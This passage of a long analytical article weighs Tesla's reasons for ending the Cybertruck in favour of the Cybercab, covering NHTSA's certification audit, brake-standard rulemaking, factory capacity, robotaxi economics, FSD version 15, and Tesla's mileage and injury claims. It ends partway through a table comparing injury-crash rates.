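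A week after the launch, on 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests, which CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* describes. The main ones were:

- whether a person can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, whether Tesla relied on such controls to certify it, and how removing them would be lawful
- which requirements Tesla decided were inapplicable, and its full justification for each
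- how a car with no foot brake meets the rule that requires one
- any information suggesting that the car fails a standard, even from tests that Tesla considers invalid
- how the car complies without an exemption

A responsible company officer had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. This makes evasion risky, especially for the request about unfavourable tests, since Tesla can't leave out a failed test just because it disagrees with the test's method.

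NHTSA wanted the answers by 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got 30 days, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). The public version of Tesla's response contains only the sentence "The entirety of this file is confidential business information," but NHTSA's investigators can read the full response.

Tesla might have good reasons to keep some of its answers secret, such as test results or drawings of the brakes. Its reading of a published regulation seems harder to justify as a trade secret, unless Tesla doesn't want Zoox and others to copy it. But the crash descriptions that Tesla once kept secret turned out to be mostly mild, so its secrecy is poor evidence that its answers are bad. NHTSA had apparently not ruled on the certification by early December 2026.

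NHTSA opened the second file on 9 October, after someone petitioned it to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis, including the Cybercab, break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and opening the file means only that the agency is deciding whether to investigate. The complaint is believable, though, given the Austin police's earlier concern about speeding.

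As the petition shows, a car certified as meeting every federal standard can still have a safety defect, which NHTSA can make the company fix. The agency already had several investigations open into Tesla's driving software. One covers crashes in fog, glare and other conditions that reduce visibility, including a crash that killed a pedestrian. Another covers dozens of incidents in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. These investigations involve the software Tesla sells to drivers, but the Cybercab runs on a variant of it. Even if Tesla wins the argument over the pedal, NHTSA could order a recall over how the car drives.

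### NHTSA rewrites its standards

NHTSA is trying to remove the requirements that cause Tesla's problem. When it announced the audit, NHTSA said it had begun eight rulemakings over the previous year to adapt its standards to driverless vehicles, and hoped to finish them "in the coming months". To change a standard, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and issue a final rule.

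In July, NHTSA published a list of nine entries in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency doesn't explain why the list has nine. The table compares the list with the standards from which NHTSA exempted Zoox.

| Standard | Subject | Stage in July 2026 | Zoox exempt from parts of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Controls and displays | planned | no |
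| 102 | Gear selection | proposed | no |
| 103 and 104 | Windscreen defrosting and wiping | proposed | yes |
| 108 | Lights | planned | yes |
| 110 | Tyre information labels | proposed | no |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear view | planned | yes |
| 126 | Electronic stability control | planned | no |
| 135 | Brakes | proposed | yes |
| 201 and 208 | Sun visors and warning labels | planned | yes |
| 205 | Window glass | not on the list | yes |

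The brake proposal, published on 26 June, matters most for the Cybercab. It would require pedals and hand controls only in cars that a person can drive. A driverless car would still have to stop in the same distance, but the test would start when the computer sends the command to brake, not when a foot presses the pedal. The systems that operate the brakes would have to be in the car, so a company couldn't rely on a remote signal to stop it. Any brake warning light would have to be visible from every seat, because a passenger might want to get out.

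Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that NHTSA wants to change how a car can comply, without relaxing the braking performance it must achieve. The proposal doesn't cover whether the software applies the brakes at the right time, and NHTSA takes no position yet on how a passenger should be able to tell a driverless car to stop. The agency is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving.

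Comments on the brake proposal closed on 27 July 2026. The final rule could come quickly, because the Trump administration and the industry both want it. But NHTSA took two years, from March 2020 to March 2022, to turn its earlier proposal on crash protection into a final rule. At that pace the brake rule would arrive in mid-2028, almost a year after the last Cybertruck. The rule on mirrors would come later, because NHTSA hadn't proposed it by July. The Cybercab has no mirrors either, so a new brake rule might not be enough to make it legal.

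Congress could also help Tesla by raising the limit of 2,500 vehicles, which NHTSA can't raise because it is set by federal statute. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2017 that would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never passed it. Sidley wrote in June 2026 that Congress was still considering legislation on driverless vehicles. Even a limit of 100,000 would be below the capacity Tesla lists for the Cybercab in Texas.

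### What the audit could mean for the factory

NHTSA could close the audit and let the certification stand. Tesla could then build any number of Cybercabs, while Zoox would be limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for following the procedure that NHTSA had steered it towards. Zoox would presumably want to certify its own vehicle again. NHTSA would also be accepting a car with no foot brake under a rule that the agency says requires one, which would be awkward unless it changed the rule first.

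If NHTSA instead found that the car didn't comply, Tesla would have to recall the Cybercabs it had built and couldn't lawfully put new ones on the road until it fixed the problem. The usual remedy is to fit the missing part, but NHTSA considers a brake pedal in front of a passenger a hazard. Tesla could ask the agency to excuse it from the recall on the grounds that the fault is inconsequential to safety, as carmakers often do over a misprinted label. That might spare the existing cars from a recall, but it wouldn't let Tesla keep making more. Tesla could also challenge the finding in court.

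The Zoox case ended with an exemption, and NHTSA has made exemptions easier for Tesla to use. In July the agency announced a rule that lets its administrator exempt vehicles a company has already built, so the first 1,000 Cybercabs could qualify. At 200 cars a month, Tesla would build 2,400 in a year, just within the exemption's limit of 2,500. Building 2,500 cars a year would use only a fiftieth of the Cybercab line, so Tesla wouldn't need any of the Cybertruck's space. An exemption would therefore keep the taxi service going but remove the reason Musk gave for closing the truck line.

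Revised standards would suit Tesla best because it could then certify new Cybercabs without dispute or limit. But new standards normally apply only to cars built after they take effect, so Tesla might still need an exemption or some other settlement for Cybercabs built earlier. The more it builds before then, the more could have an uncertain legal status.

Axios describes Tesla's strategy as a game of chicken, a bet that NHTSA will either accept its reading of the rules or change them before the dispute becomes serious. The bet is reasonable. Moravy told investors that Tesla had "a great relationship" with NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, and had been open with the agency about the Cybercab for years. Morrison has called the requirements pointless barriers. But he also opened the audit on the first day of service and said NHTSA had to make sure companies followed "all of our laws".

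Musk announced the end of the Cybertruck a week after Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due, without waiting for the agency's decision. He doesn't have to close the Cybertruck line until the end of summer 2027, so he has time to change his mind if NHTSA rules against the Cybercab. Tesla could also keep its taxi service running with Model Ys.

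## Why Tesla is ending the truck: the explanations compared

Musk says Tesla is closing the Cybertruck line to make room for the Cybercab. There are at least three other explanations. Tesla may be giving up on a truck that too few people bought, it may expect to earn more by using its batteries and engineers for robotaxis, or Musk may want to please shareholders who are paying for self-driving cars. All four could be true at once, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

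### Does the Cybercab need the room?

The best argument for Musk's explanation is the size of his targets. According to TipRanks, he has said a single factory could eventually build 2 to 3 million Cybercabs a year, and possibly 5 million. Even 2 million would require about 16 times Tesla's current Cybercab capacity in Texas. Leong (2026), in *Musk Reveals Why Tesla Is Suddenly Pulling The Plug On Its Cybertruck*, described the truck's part of the factory floor as "desperately needed" for the robotaxi plans.

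But Tesla was using very little of either line when Musk made the announcement.

| Line in Texas | Listed capacity a year | Estimated yearly rate in 2026 | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybertruck | over 125,000 | 15,400 to 28,000 | 12 to 22% |
| Cybercab | over 125,000 | about 2,400 | 2% |

Tesla listed the truck line's capacity at more than 125,000 a year in October 2025 and hasn't changed the figure since. The lower estimate for the truck is its American sales pace, and the higher one is the most Tesla can have built at the third-quarter rate. The Cybercab estimate is rougher because it comes from NHTSA's figure of 1,000 cars about five months after production began. EVwire (2026) calculated that the Cybercab line could make more than 340 cars a day at full speed, so it could have built all 1,000 in three days.

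Tesla also set up the Cybercab line without taking any capacity from the truck. In April 2026, it listed the Cybercab as in pilot production, with no capacity figure. By July, the Cybercab's listed capacity was more than 125,000, and the truck's was unchanged. Listed capacity for the Model Y at the Texas factory also rose, from over 250,000 a year in Tesla's July letter to over 375,000 in October, according to 苏.

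So if Tesla needs the truck's space for the Cybercab, it needs it for later growth. Tesla hasn't published the floor area of the truck line, so any estimate of how many Cybercabs could be built there is crude. Suppose that the line takes up as much space per vehicle as a conventional one, and that the unboxed method needs 40 per cent less, as Tesla predicted in 2023. The truck's space would then hold a line for about 208,000 Cybercabs a year (125,000 ÷ 0.6). The existing line would bring the total to about 333,000, a sixth of Musk's target of 2 million, so he would still need several times as much space again to reach it.

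Tesla can't build Cybercabs on the Cybertruck line without major changes, because it builds the two vehicles so differently. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, told investors in April 2025 that there are "always limitations" on how many body shapes an existing line can build (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk’s robotaxi could be Tesla’s final all-new EV*). Tesla could keep the building, its power supply and perhaps, with new moulds, the casting machines. It would probably have to replace most of the rest, which fits the Reuters headline about dismantling the line.

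### Why wait until 2027?

Tesla has ordinary reasons to wait almost a year before freeing the space, though the delay would be strange if it were short of space. It has trucks to deliver, suppliers to wind down and spare parts to stock, and it has to design and order the equipment for a second Cybercab line. It also had no urgent use for the space because it had a surplus of Cybercabs.

There will also be a gap between the old line stopping and the new one starting. Tesla finished building the Model S and Model X around the middle of 2026. By July it had removed their lines in California and was installing equipment to build its Optimus robots, which it expected to start producing later in the year. If the change in Texas also takes about six months, Tesla will start building Cybercabs in the truck's space around spring 2028, slowly at first.

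Musk's extension of the truck's life to the end of summer 2027 is stronger evidence than the original date that Tesla was not short of factory space in 2026. It delays the new line by about two and a half months, or 26,000 Cybercabs at 125,000 a year, which is many times the number Tesla had built by then. Musk could be sentimental about the truck because the delay would cost Tesla very little, at least while Cybercabs were standing idle. His explanation is believable as a plan for 2028 and beyond, but not as a response to a shortage in 2026.

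### Was the truck selling too badly to keep?

When a line built for 125,000 trucks a year makes only 15,400, each truck carries about eight times as much of the fixed costs, such as machinery and maintenance, as it would at full capacity. Kumar reported that worldwide deliveries of "Other Models", which include the Cybertruck, fell by 48 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, from 15,933 to 8,295. However, the end of the Model S and Model X caused some of that fall.

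Closing the line also fits a policy Tesla had already announced. In April 2025 Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, told investors that "the full utilization of our factories is the primary goal". He was talking about cheaper versions of existing cars, but a company with that goal has a reason to close a line it barely uses.

Tesla would almost certainly have kept the Cybertruck if it had sold well. At 250,000 trucks a year and $84,990 each, the price of the middle version before the November increases, it would have brought in about $21 billion, a fifth of the company's revenue. Musk would have been unlikely to give that up for a taxi that had been in service for two months.

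The Cybercab could still be a real reason for ending the truck. If Tesla had chosen by sales alone, it should have ended the truck before the Model S and Model X, but it ended those two first.

| | Model S and Model X | Cybertruck |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | January 2026 | November 2026 |
| Replacement on the factory floor | Optimus robots | Cybercabs |
| Listed capacity a year | 100,000 | over 125,000 |
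| Approximate yearly sales | 30,000 | 15,400 |
| Sales as a share of capacity | 30% | 12% |
| Time from announcement to planned end | about 5 months | about 10½ months |
| Replacement already in production | no | yes |

The sales figure of 30,000 for the Model S and Model X comes from Gary Black of the investment firm The Future Fund. Teslarati (2026) quotes him complaining in January that the two cars had loyal buyers and were "highly profitable", and that Tesla should have discontinued the Cybertruck instead. WardsAuto gives the two models a larger share of Tesla's 2025 production, around 3 per cent, than Black's figure, which would be just under 2 per cent. The WardsAuto share seems to include the Cybertruck, since Tesla built only about 54,000 of all its low-volume models that year.

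Black had a good case based on sales alone. But the Model S dated from 2012 and the Model X from 2015, so Tesla would soon have had to pay to redesign them or let them fall further behind. Tesla also built them in the factory where it wanted to make robots. Musk said the cars deserved an "honorable discharge" and set a long-term goal of building a million Optimus robots a year in their place. Low sales seem to put a Tesla model at risk, but which model Tesla drops first also depends on what Musk wants to build in the same factory.

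The precedent of the Model S and Model X is also some evidence that Musk's reason for ending the truck is sincere. Tesla removed those production lines and started installing robot equipment. It would have had no need to hurry with the equipment if the replacement were only a polite way to end a failing product.

Tesla would probably have ended the Cybertruck eventually even without the Cybercab, since Ford stopped building the F-150 Lightning in a year when it sold 27,307 of them. But Tesla might have kept the truck for a few more years, because an idle line costs less to keep when nothing else could use the space, and the company had just raised the truck's price twice without running out of orders.

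### What Tesla gives up

Tesla doesn't publish the truck's revenue, but multiplying estimated sales by list prices gives a reasonable range. Its total revenue over the four quarters to September 2026 was $103.6 billion. That is the sum of three quarters from Tesla's July letter and the $28.05 billion that Lambert (2026) reported for the third quarter in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*.

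| Assumption | Trucks a year | Average price | Yearly revenue | Share of Tesla's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 15,400 | $59,990 | $0.92bn | 0.9% |
| Middle | 15,400 | $84,990 | $1.31bn | 1.3% |
| High sales | 30,000 | $84,990 | $2.55bn | 2.5% |

The low price is the February 2026 offer, so it is too low to represent a whole year. The high sales figure is based on Electrek's estimate for the third quarter. Even with that figure, the truck brings in only about 2.5% of Tesla's revenue.

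The lost profit is harder to estimate. In the third quarter, Tesla's gross margin on cars, the share of the price left after the cost of making them, was 18.1 per cent. That excludes the regulatory credits it sells to other carmakers. If the truck earned the same margin, Tesla would make about $15,400 on each one, or $237 million a year in the middle case. The true figure is probably lower, because the truck is complicated and its production line is nearly empty. Musk said only that the truck wasn't unprofitable.

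If the truck does earn that much, closing its line is an expensive way to free up space. At the German project's cost of 3,000 euros per car of yearly capacity, a line for another 125,000 Cybercabs would cost 375 million euros, or about two years of the truck's gross profit. The space alone should cost less, because Tesla would have to buy much of the equipment wherever it put the line. In July Tesla told shareholders that it wanted to make better use of its existing factories before building new ones, but it announced the German building only ten days after the decision on the truck. Closing the truck line to save space therefore makes financial sense mainly if the truck earns much less than Tesla's average, or if building in Texas is much slower or more expensive than in Germany.

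### What a Cybercab would have to earn

Tesla can make money from a Cybercab by selling it or by keeping it and selling rides. Selling Cybercabs wouldn't quickly replace the truck. At $30,000 each, Tesla would have to sell about 43,600 a year to match $1.31 billion of truck revenue. If the margin were also 18.1 per cent, it would make a gross profit of about $5,400 on each one, so it would have to sell nearly three to match one truck. Kumar reports that Tesla hoped to begin deliveries to outside customers in 2026.

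A Cybercab that carries passengers could earn far more, because it brings in money every day. Its yearly profit is the number of paid miles it drives in a year multiplied by the difference between the fare and the cost per mile. The table uses assumed fares, distances and costs to show how many Cybercabs it would take to replace the truck's estimated $237 million.

| Case | Fare per mile | Paid miles a day | Cost per paid mile | Yearly profit per car | Cybercabs needed |
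|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | $1.00 | 100 | $0.60 | $14,600 | 16,200 |
| Higher fare | $1.50 | 100 | $0.60 | $32,850 | 7,200 |
| Lower fare | $0.80 | 100 | $0.60 | $7,300 | 32,500 |
| Busier car | $1.00 | 150 | $0.60 | $21,900 | 10,800 |
| Cheaper to run | $1.00 | 100 | $0.40 | $21,900 | 10,800 |
| Dearer to run | $1.00 | 100 | $1.00 | $0 | no number is enough |
| Musk's forecast fare | $0.40 | 100 | $0.60 | −$7,300 | no number is enough |

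A fare of $1 a mile is two and a half times the top of Musk's 2024 forecast. A hundred paid miles a day seems feasible, since Tesla's driverless cars apparently covered about 175 miles a day each in August, including empty trips. The Cybercab could also do a day's driving on one charge, since EVwire reports that a filing with the Environmental Protection Agency lists its range as 418 miles.

The cost per mile is the most uncertain number. It includes the car, charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance, empty trips and the remote workers who help when a car gets stuck. A $30,000 car that drives 100 paid miles a day for five years costs about 16 cents a mile. In the central case, that leaves 44 cents a mile for everything else. If each remote worker could look after only a few cars, their wages alone might use up most of that.

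At Musk's fare of 40 cents a mile, Tesla would have to cut the total cost below 40 cents a mile to make a profit. If it got the cost down to 20 cents and each car drove 150 paid miles a day, it would need about 21,600 Cybercabs to replace the truck. Musk's forecast is therefore possible, but only if the cars need little human help.

In the central case, Tesla would need about 16,200 Cybercabs, 360 times the 45 it had registered in Texas at the launch. The existing line could build that many in about seven weeks at its full rate, without using any of the truck's space. It would be harder to get the cars approved, put them into service and keep them busy.

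### Batteries, engineers and money

The central case supports Musk's "opportunity cost" argument. A truck earns $15,400 once, while a Cybercab would make $73,000 if it ran for five years. If the taxi business works, Musk would be right to stop building trucks even if every truck made a profit.

However, the cells are much more valuable in a Cybercab only if it carries paying passengers for years. At the usual estimates of pack size, the cells in one Cybertruck would make 2.5 to 3 Cybercabs, which Tesla could sell for roughly $74,000 to $92,000. That is about the same as the $84,990 price of one truck.

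The battery shortage is a better reason to build more Model Ys than to build more Cybercabs. On 21 October Musk said that demand for Tesla's vehicles was well ahead of production, mainly because of its driving software (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla vehicle demand exceeding production*). A Model Y with a waiting buyer brings in money at once. Tesla could use the truck's cells for Model Ys until it has somewhere to send more Cybercabs, which would make the decision more sensible than it seems from Musk's short announcement.

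Tesla may be shorter of engineers than of batteries. The truck's unusual design and its recalls have presumably taken a lot of their time. Hetzner reported in 2025 that projects competing with the robotaxi and Optimus would struggle to get approval at Tesla. Ending the truck would free engineers who already know how to make steer-by-wire and 48-volt electronics work. Tesla hasn't said how many engineers work on the truck, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

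Money is the least convincing part of the argument, since Tesla has plenty of cash. 苏 reports that Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, 69 per cent more than a year earlier.

### Was the announcement for shareholders?

Tesla's share price depends on businesses that barely exist yet. Before the market opened on 6 November, investors were paying 189 times the profit analysts expected over the next year, against a five-year average of 108, according to *Tesla Rebounds 5% as Musk Ends Cybertruck to Make Room* (Hanson, 2026). Analysts expected adjusted earnings of $3.24 a share in 2028, less than the $4.07 Tesla earned in 2022. Shareholders who pay that much must expect robotaxis and robots to make far larger profits later.

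This gives Musk a reason to present any decision as good news about self-driving. Tesla was worth roughly $1.1 trillion on 5 November, when its 3.24 billion or so shares closed at $343.69. A rise of half a per cent would add about $5.6 billion, which is more than four years of the truck's revenue. Musk would have found it much more attractive to tell investors that the Cybercab needed the truck's space than that the truck had failed.

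Musk's own pay also gives him a slight incentive to favor the Cybercab. His 2025 pay award includes driverless robotaxis in its running total of deliveries, so a Cybercab in service counts as much as a truck sold to a customer, and the Cybercab should be much cheaper to build.

Tesla had already changed the truck's prices when Musk posted his announcement, which suggests some preparation, although the timing looks suspicious at first. He posted less than ten hours after the market closed on 5 November, a day on which Tesla's shares fell by 10.77 per cent. His post also left out most of what investors wanted to know, including the Cybercab's production timeline and manufacturing costs. Seth Goldstein, an analyst at Morningstar, had written in September that the Cybercab launch gave neither.

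By about midday in New York on 6 November, Tesla's shares were up 5 per cent. It would be easy to conclude that investors liked the news, but other shares that had fallen with Tesla's rose too:

| Company | Rise during 6 November |
|---|---|
| Rocket Lab | 11% |
| Credo Technology | 6% |
| Tesla | 5% |
| Applied Materials | 5% |
| Lumentum | 4% |

Hanson attributes most of Tesla's rise to this general recovery. Kumar blames the previous day's fall on a wider sell-off in technology shares. Hanson adds that Tesla also fell because the Democrats' success in the midterm elections had made a merger with SpaceX look slower. By midday the shares had recovered only about two-fifths of that loss. Because so many things were moving the price, the rise is almost no evidence about the truck.

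The share price gives Musk a motive for how he described the decision, but doesn't explain the decision itself very well. He had the same motive throughout 2025 and 2026, and could have praised the Cybercab without ending the truck. The January precedent isn't clear evidence that investors reward Tesla for ending models. Tesla's shares rose after Musk announced the end of the Model S and Model X, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla To Eliminate Model S & Model X To Make Robots* (2026) complained that investors were ignoring dismal results. But Tesla published those results at the same time as the announcement, so the rise can't be clearly attributed to the end of the two cars.

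### Giving up a truck for a taxi under federal review

Hanson thinks Tesla "made the right call" because the slow-selling truck costs little to give up, which is true in terms of revenue. The regulatory risk also seems smaller than it first appears, since NHTSA is rewriting its rules and Musk still has time to change his mind. If Tesla waited for every rule to be final before planning a second line, it might wait years longer for the extra cars.

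Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives, was more enthusiastic about the company as a whole. He kept a price target of $500, about 45 per cent above the close on 5 November, and called Tesla "one of the clearest ways to own physical AI". His argument is about the value of robots and self-driving cars, not the truck, but anyone who accepts it has little reason to care about a model that brings in 1.3 per cent of revenue.

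The case against this explanation is that Tesla can legally sell the truck, while the regulator has questioned the Cybercab's certification. If Tesla got only an exemption like Zoox's, it would have no use for the truck's space. Full approval wouldn't be enough to create a need for the space either. On Tesla's July call with investors, management said that demand for robotaxis would far exceed supply, but that expansion depended on reliability, according to the summary in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and a second production line wouldn't make the software more reliable.

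After Tesla cut its spending forecast in October, Josh Gilbert, an analyst at eToro, told Reuters that the reduction raised questions about a company "priced on Cybercab and Optimus". He said this two weeks before the truck announcement, but closing the truck line makes Tesla depend even more on those two products. MarketBeat made a similar point about the end of the Model S and Model X. It expected Tesla to lose little revenue by ending those models, but to face a greater risk of delays and heavy spending as it moved into robots.

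Some owners object for simpler reasons. Victor Botnari, the Las Vegas repairer, told Newsweek that ending the truck "doesn't make sense" because everyone who drives one loves it. Owners' enthusiasm alone doesn't create enough demand to keep a factory busy, but Tesla risks annoying some of its most loyal customers. TechRadar's *RIP Cybertruck* reported that fans feared for other models too. They have some reason to worry. Information Age reported that Musk said in January that Tesla would in the long term make only autonomous vehicles, apart from the next Roadster sports car. The Model 3 and Model Y seem safe for now because they make up 98 per cent of Tesla's output.

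Tesla could avoid much of the risk by keeping the truck line until NHTSA decides on the Cybercab and the existing Cybercab line is near capacity. At average margins, another year of trucks would earn up to about $237 million in gross profit. Tesla would lose hardly any Cybercab rides that year, because a new line in the same space would still be under construction or just starting up. It would lose more rides later if it solved its software and regulatory problems quickly and then had to wait an extra year for more cars. Musk is betting that Tesla will solve those problems by about 2028, but his poor record with robotaxi forecasts is a good reason to keep the truck line a little longer.

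## Cybercab sales and driverless mileage after the announcement

Tesla opened Cybercab orders to private buyers on 13 November 2026, a week after Musk announced the end of the Cybertruck. Orders were by invitation only, and the price was $29,990, which kept Musk's 2024 promise of a price under $30,000. Buyers must also put down a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and pay $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription", with the first month included in the price, according to *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026). Tesla planned to deliver the first cars in Austin in December.

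Over five years, the subscription would add $17,641 (59 × $299) to the cost of owning the car, bringing the total to $47,631 before electricity, insurance and repairs. At a fare of $1 a mile, the same money would buy about 26 miles of taxi rides a day over that period. Someone who travels less would probably save money by using the taxi service, unless the car has a good resale value. However, an owner doesn't have to wait for a car, which would have been a big advantage in Dallas in April.

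A private Cybercab can drive itself only inside the areas Tesla has approved, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Because the car has no steering wheel, its owner can't take over at the boundary, as a Model Y owner could, and needs another car for trips outside the area.

Musk has also suggested that owners could eventually add their cars to Tesla's taxi service and withdraw them at will, a cross between Uber and Airbnb, but he gave no start date. When an investor asked about owning a Cybercab, Musk warned that "the taxi life is a hard life" because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars, as Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports.

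### Why Tesla is selling so few

Musk said on 3 December that Tesla would sell only "a few" Cybercabs that month and more in 2027. His main reason for caution was that owners can't free a stuck car. If a Model Y stops in front of a blocked road, the person inside can drive it away, but only Tesla's remote staff can move a stuck Cybercab. Tesla is writing software to let owners recover their own cars, and Musk expected it within one or two weeks, 财联社 reports. If Tesla waits for it, the first deliveries can't come before about 10 December.

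Recovering a car safely is difficult. Tesla's trained remote workers had crashed five robotaxis by the end of September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. In at least four of those cases, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own before the worker took over. Owners will have less practice than these workers, but they will be able to see the car's surroundings directly.

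On 21 October Moravy told investors that Tesla hoped to deliver Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, but was putting every one into its own fleet for now. Hogan reported in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that Musk added that the "vast majority" would stay there. Potter reported in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026* that Tesla described the first private deliveries as a small pilot to learn how ownership, delivery and fleet management would work.

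Hogan thinks this makes sense because a fleet operator can organise a taxi's charging, cleaning, maintenance and steady supply of passengers better than a private owner can. A private sale and five years of subscriptions would also bring in less money, at most about $23,000 at Tesla's average margin, against $73,000 from a taxi in the central case of the earlier comparison with the truck.

But Tesla had surplus Cybercabs that weren't earning anything, so selling some would have been profitable. The unfinished recovery software better explains why Tesla sold only a few in December, and the federal inquiry into the car's certification is another reason to go slowly. If the regulator ruled against Tesla, the problem would be harder to fix in a few hundred privately owned cars than in cars at Tesla's own depots.

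凤凰网科技 also gives 2028 as the date for deliveries to private customers. That conflicts with Musk's statement and with the December date in the same article. The writer may have confused the Cybercab with the next Roadster, which Musk expects to deliver in 2028.

### Full Self-Driving version 15

On 21 November Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to owners in North America. It said the new version was 25 times as good as the previous one at handling critical safety scenarios, and better at recognising road signs, animals, obstacles and standing water. It also said the software avoided potholes more reliably and controlled its speed more naturally in school zones. Both changes would address known complaints about the robotaxis. One of the cars had hit a pothole in Dallas in September, and the regulator was considering a petition about speeding near schools.

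The 25-fold figure covers only situations that Tesla classes as critical, so it doesn't measure the change in total crashes. It also depends on which situations Tesla chose and what it counted as handling them well. If such situations caused a fifth of all crashes and the new version made those crashes 25 times rarer, total crashes would fall by only 19 per cent (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 25 = 0.808). Tesla would have to publish crashes per mile for both versions, on similar roads, to show how much safer version 15 is.

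Tesla also reports that cars using its driver assistance have one-ninth as many major collisions as the American average. Those cars have a driver watching the road, so the figure is little help in judging a robotaxi. Potter reports that Elluswamy, Tesla's AI chief, has set an internal target of the second quarter of 2027 for a version that owners won't have to watch.

Tesla had good reasons to want better software before it expanded its taxi service. In July its managers said expansion depended on reliability, and by October the service still closed between midnight and 6 a.m. Motor1 reported that Musk blamed grey kittens for keeping the robotaxis off the road at night. The same software weakness would matter in every new city, because a fault that causes one bad stop a week in a small fleet causes ten in a fleet ten times the size.

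However, expansion can't have depended entirely on version 15, since the robotaxis' mileage was already rising quickly in September and October. The Cybercab spread more slowly. It was still carrying passengers only in Austin in late October, had reached Dallas by early December and was due in Miami on 10 December. That timing fits with Tesla waiting for the new software, but Tesla also needed time to set up depots and support staff.

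### Ten million miles

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven more than ten million autonomous miles. The table shows how quickly the total grew. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* gives the July figure. Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026) confirms the 3 September figure. The September total comes from Motorhead. The October total comes from Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, which DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026) summarises.

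| Date in 2026 | Total miles | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | over 380,000 | |
| 3 September | over 1 million | 14,000 |
| 30 September | nearly 2 million | 37,000 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 61,000 |
| 2 December | over 10 million | 153,000 |

The first four figures are consistent with each other. Tesla's best week up to 18 October was 558,000 miles, or about 80,000 a day, which is plausible for the end of a period that averaged 61,000 a day. DoNews includes California among the states covered by the October total, although Tesla's cars there have human drivers. Those cars can't have contributed many miles to that total, because the driverless cars alone account for nearly all of the increase since September.

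The figure of ten million miles is less certain. Tesla gave no details, and Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it might include supervised rides or earlier testing, which could make a big difference. Tesla had roughly 580 cars with drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. At 100 miles a day each, they would cover 2.6 million miles between 18 October and 2 December.

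If all ten million miles were driverless, Tesla's weekly mileage must have grown by about 18 per cent a week after mid-October. That is very fast, but mileage in Austin had risen by 30 per cent in the week to 18 October. Tesla also seems to have had enough cars to drive that far. From the end of September to 2 December, the robotaxis would have averaged about 127,000 miles a day (8 million ÷ 63). Tesla said in December that more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas. If those cars had done all the driving, each would have covered about 127 miles a day, less than the 175 or so that each driverless Tesla apparently drove in August.

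Model Ys did much of the driving, and some Cybercabs may not have been in service. Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 1,300 Tesla robotaxis of both kinds. With 1,300 cars, the average since mid-October is about 118 miles a day per car. If 580 of those cars were still in California, the other 720 would have had to average about 210 miles a day, which is high for a city taxi but not impossible. The fleet was also smaller in October than in December, so the cars in service in October would have had to cover more miles than these averages suggest. All ten million miles could be driverless, but only Tesla can confirm it.

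### Were there really no injuries?

Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he knew of "zero injuries" involving the robotaxis. He presumably meant the driverless ones, since two people had minor injuries in 2025 in crashes involving robotaxis with monitors aboard.

Even if the robotaxis drove ten million miles without an injury crash, there would be some doubt about their true injury-crash rate. If that rate were 0.3 per million miles, Tesla would expect three injury crashes over that distance, and the chance of having none would be about 5 per cent (e to the power of −3). A rate higher than 0.3 would therefore be unlikely, and statisticians would call 0.3 the 95 per cent upper limit.

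In September a driverless Tesla Model Y carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 miles an hour, and one rider later said they had sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the summary from the federal crash reports, which class the crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation. Motorhead found one driverless crash with an injury in the reports for August and September, almost certainly the same one.

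This is a mild case, and the rider may have exaggerated. Many people wouldn't call hitting a pothole a crash. But carmakers file these reports themselves, so Tesla had told the regulator about an alleged injury before Musk told shareholders that he knew of none. Tesla also counts no injuries between 22 January and 18 October in its safety report, according to *特斯拉股东大会* (财闻, 2026). Tesla compares its record with police data on human drivers, so it may have left out an injury that nobody reported to the police.

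A fair comparison with human drivers has to count injuries in the same way. Waymo (2026) counts every crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with what human drivers would have had in the same areas. The pothole incident probably counts under that definition. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 841. That implies about 1,026 crashes for human drivers (841 ÷ 0.82) and about 185 for Waymo. The rates below assume that these figures cover the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by the end of June 2026.

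| Driver | Miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, by Waymo's estimate | 271.3 million | 1,026 expected | 3.8 |
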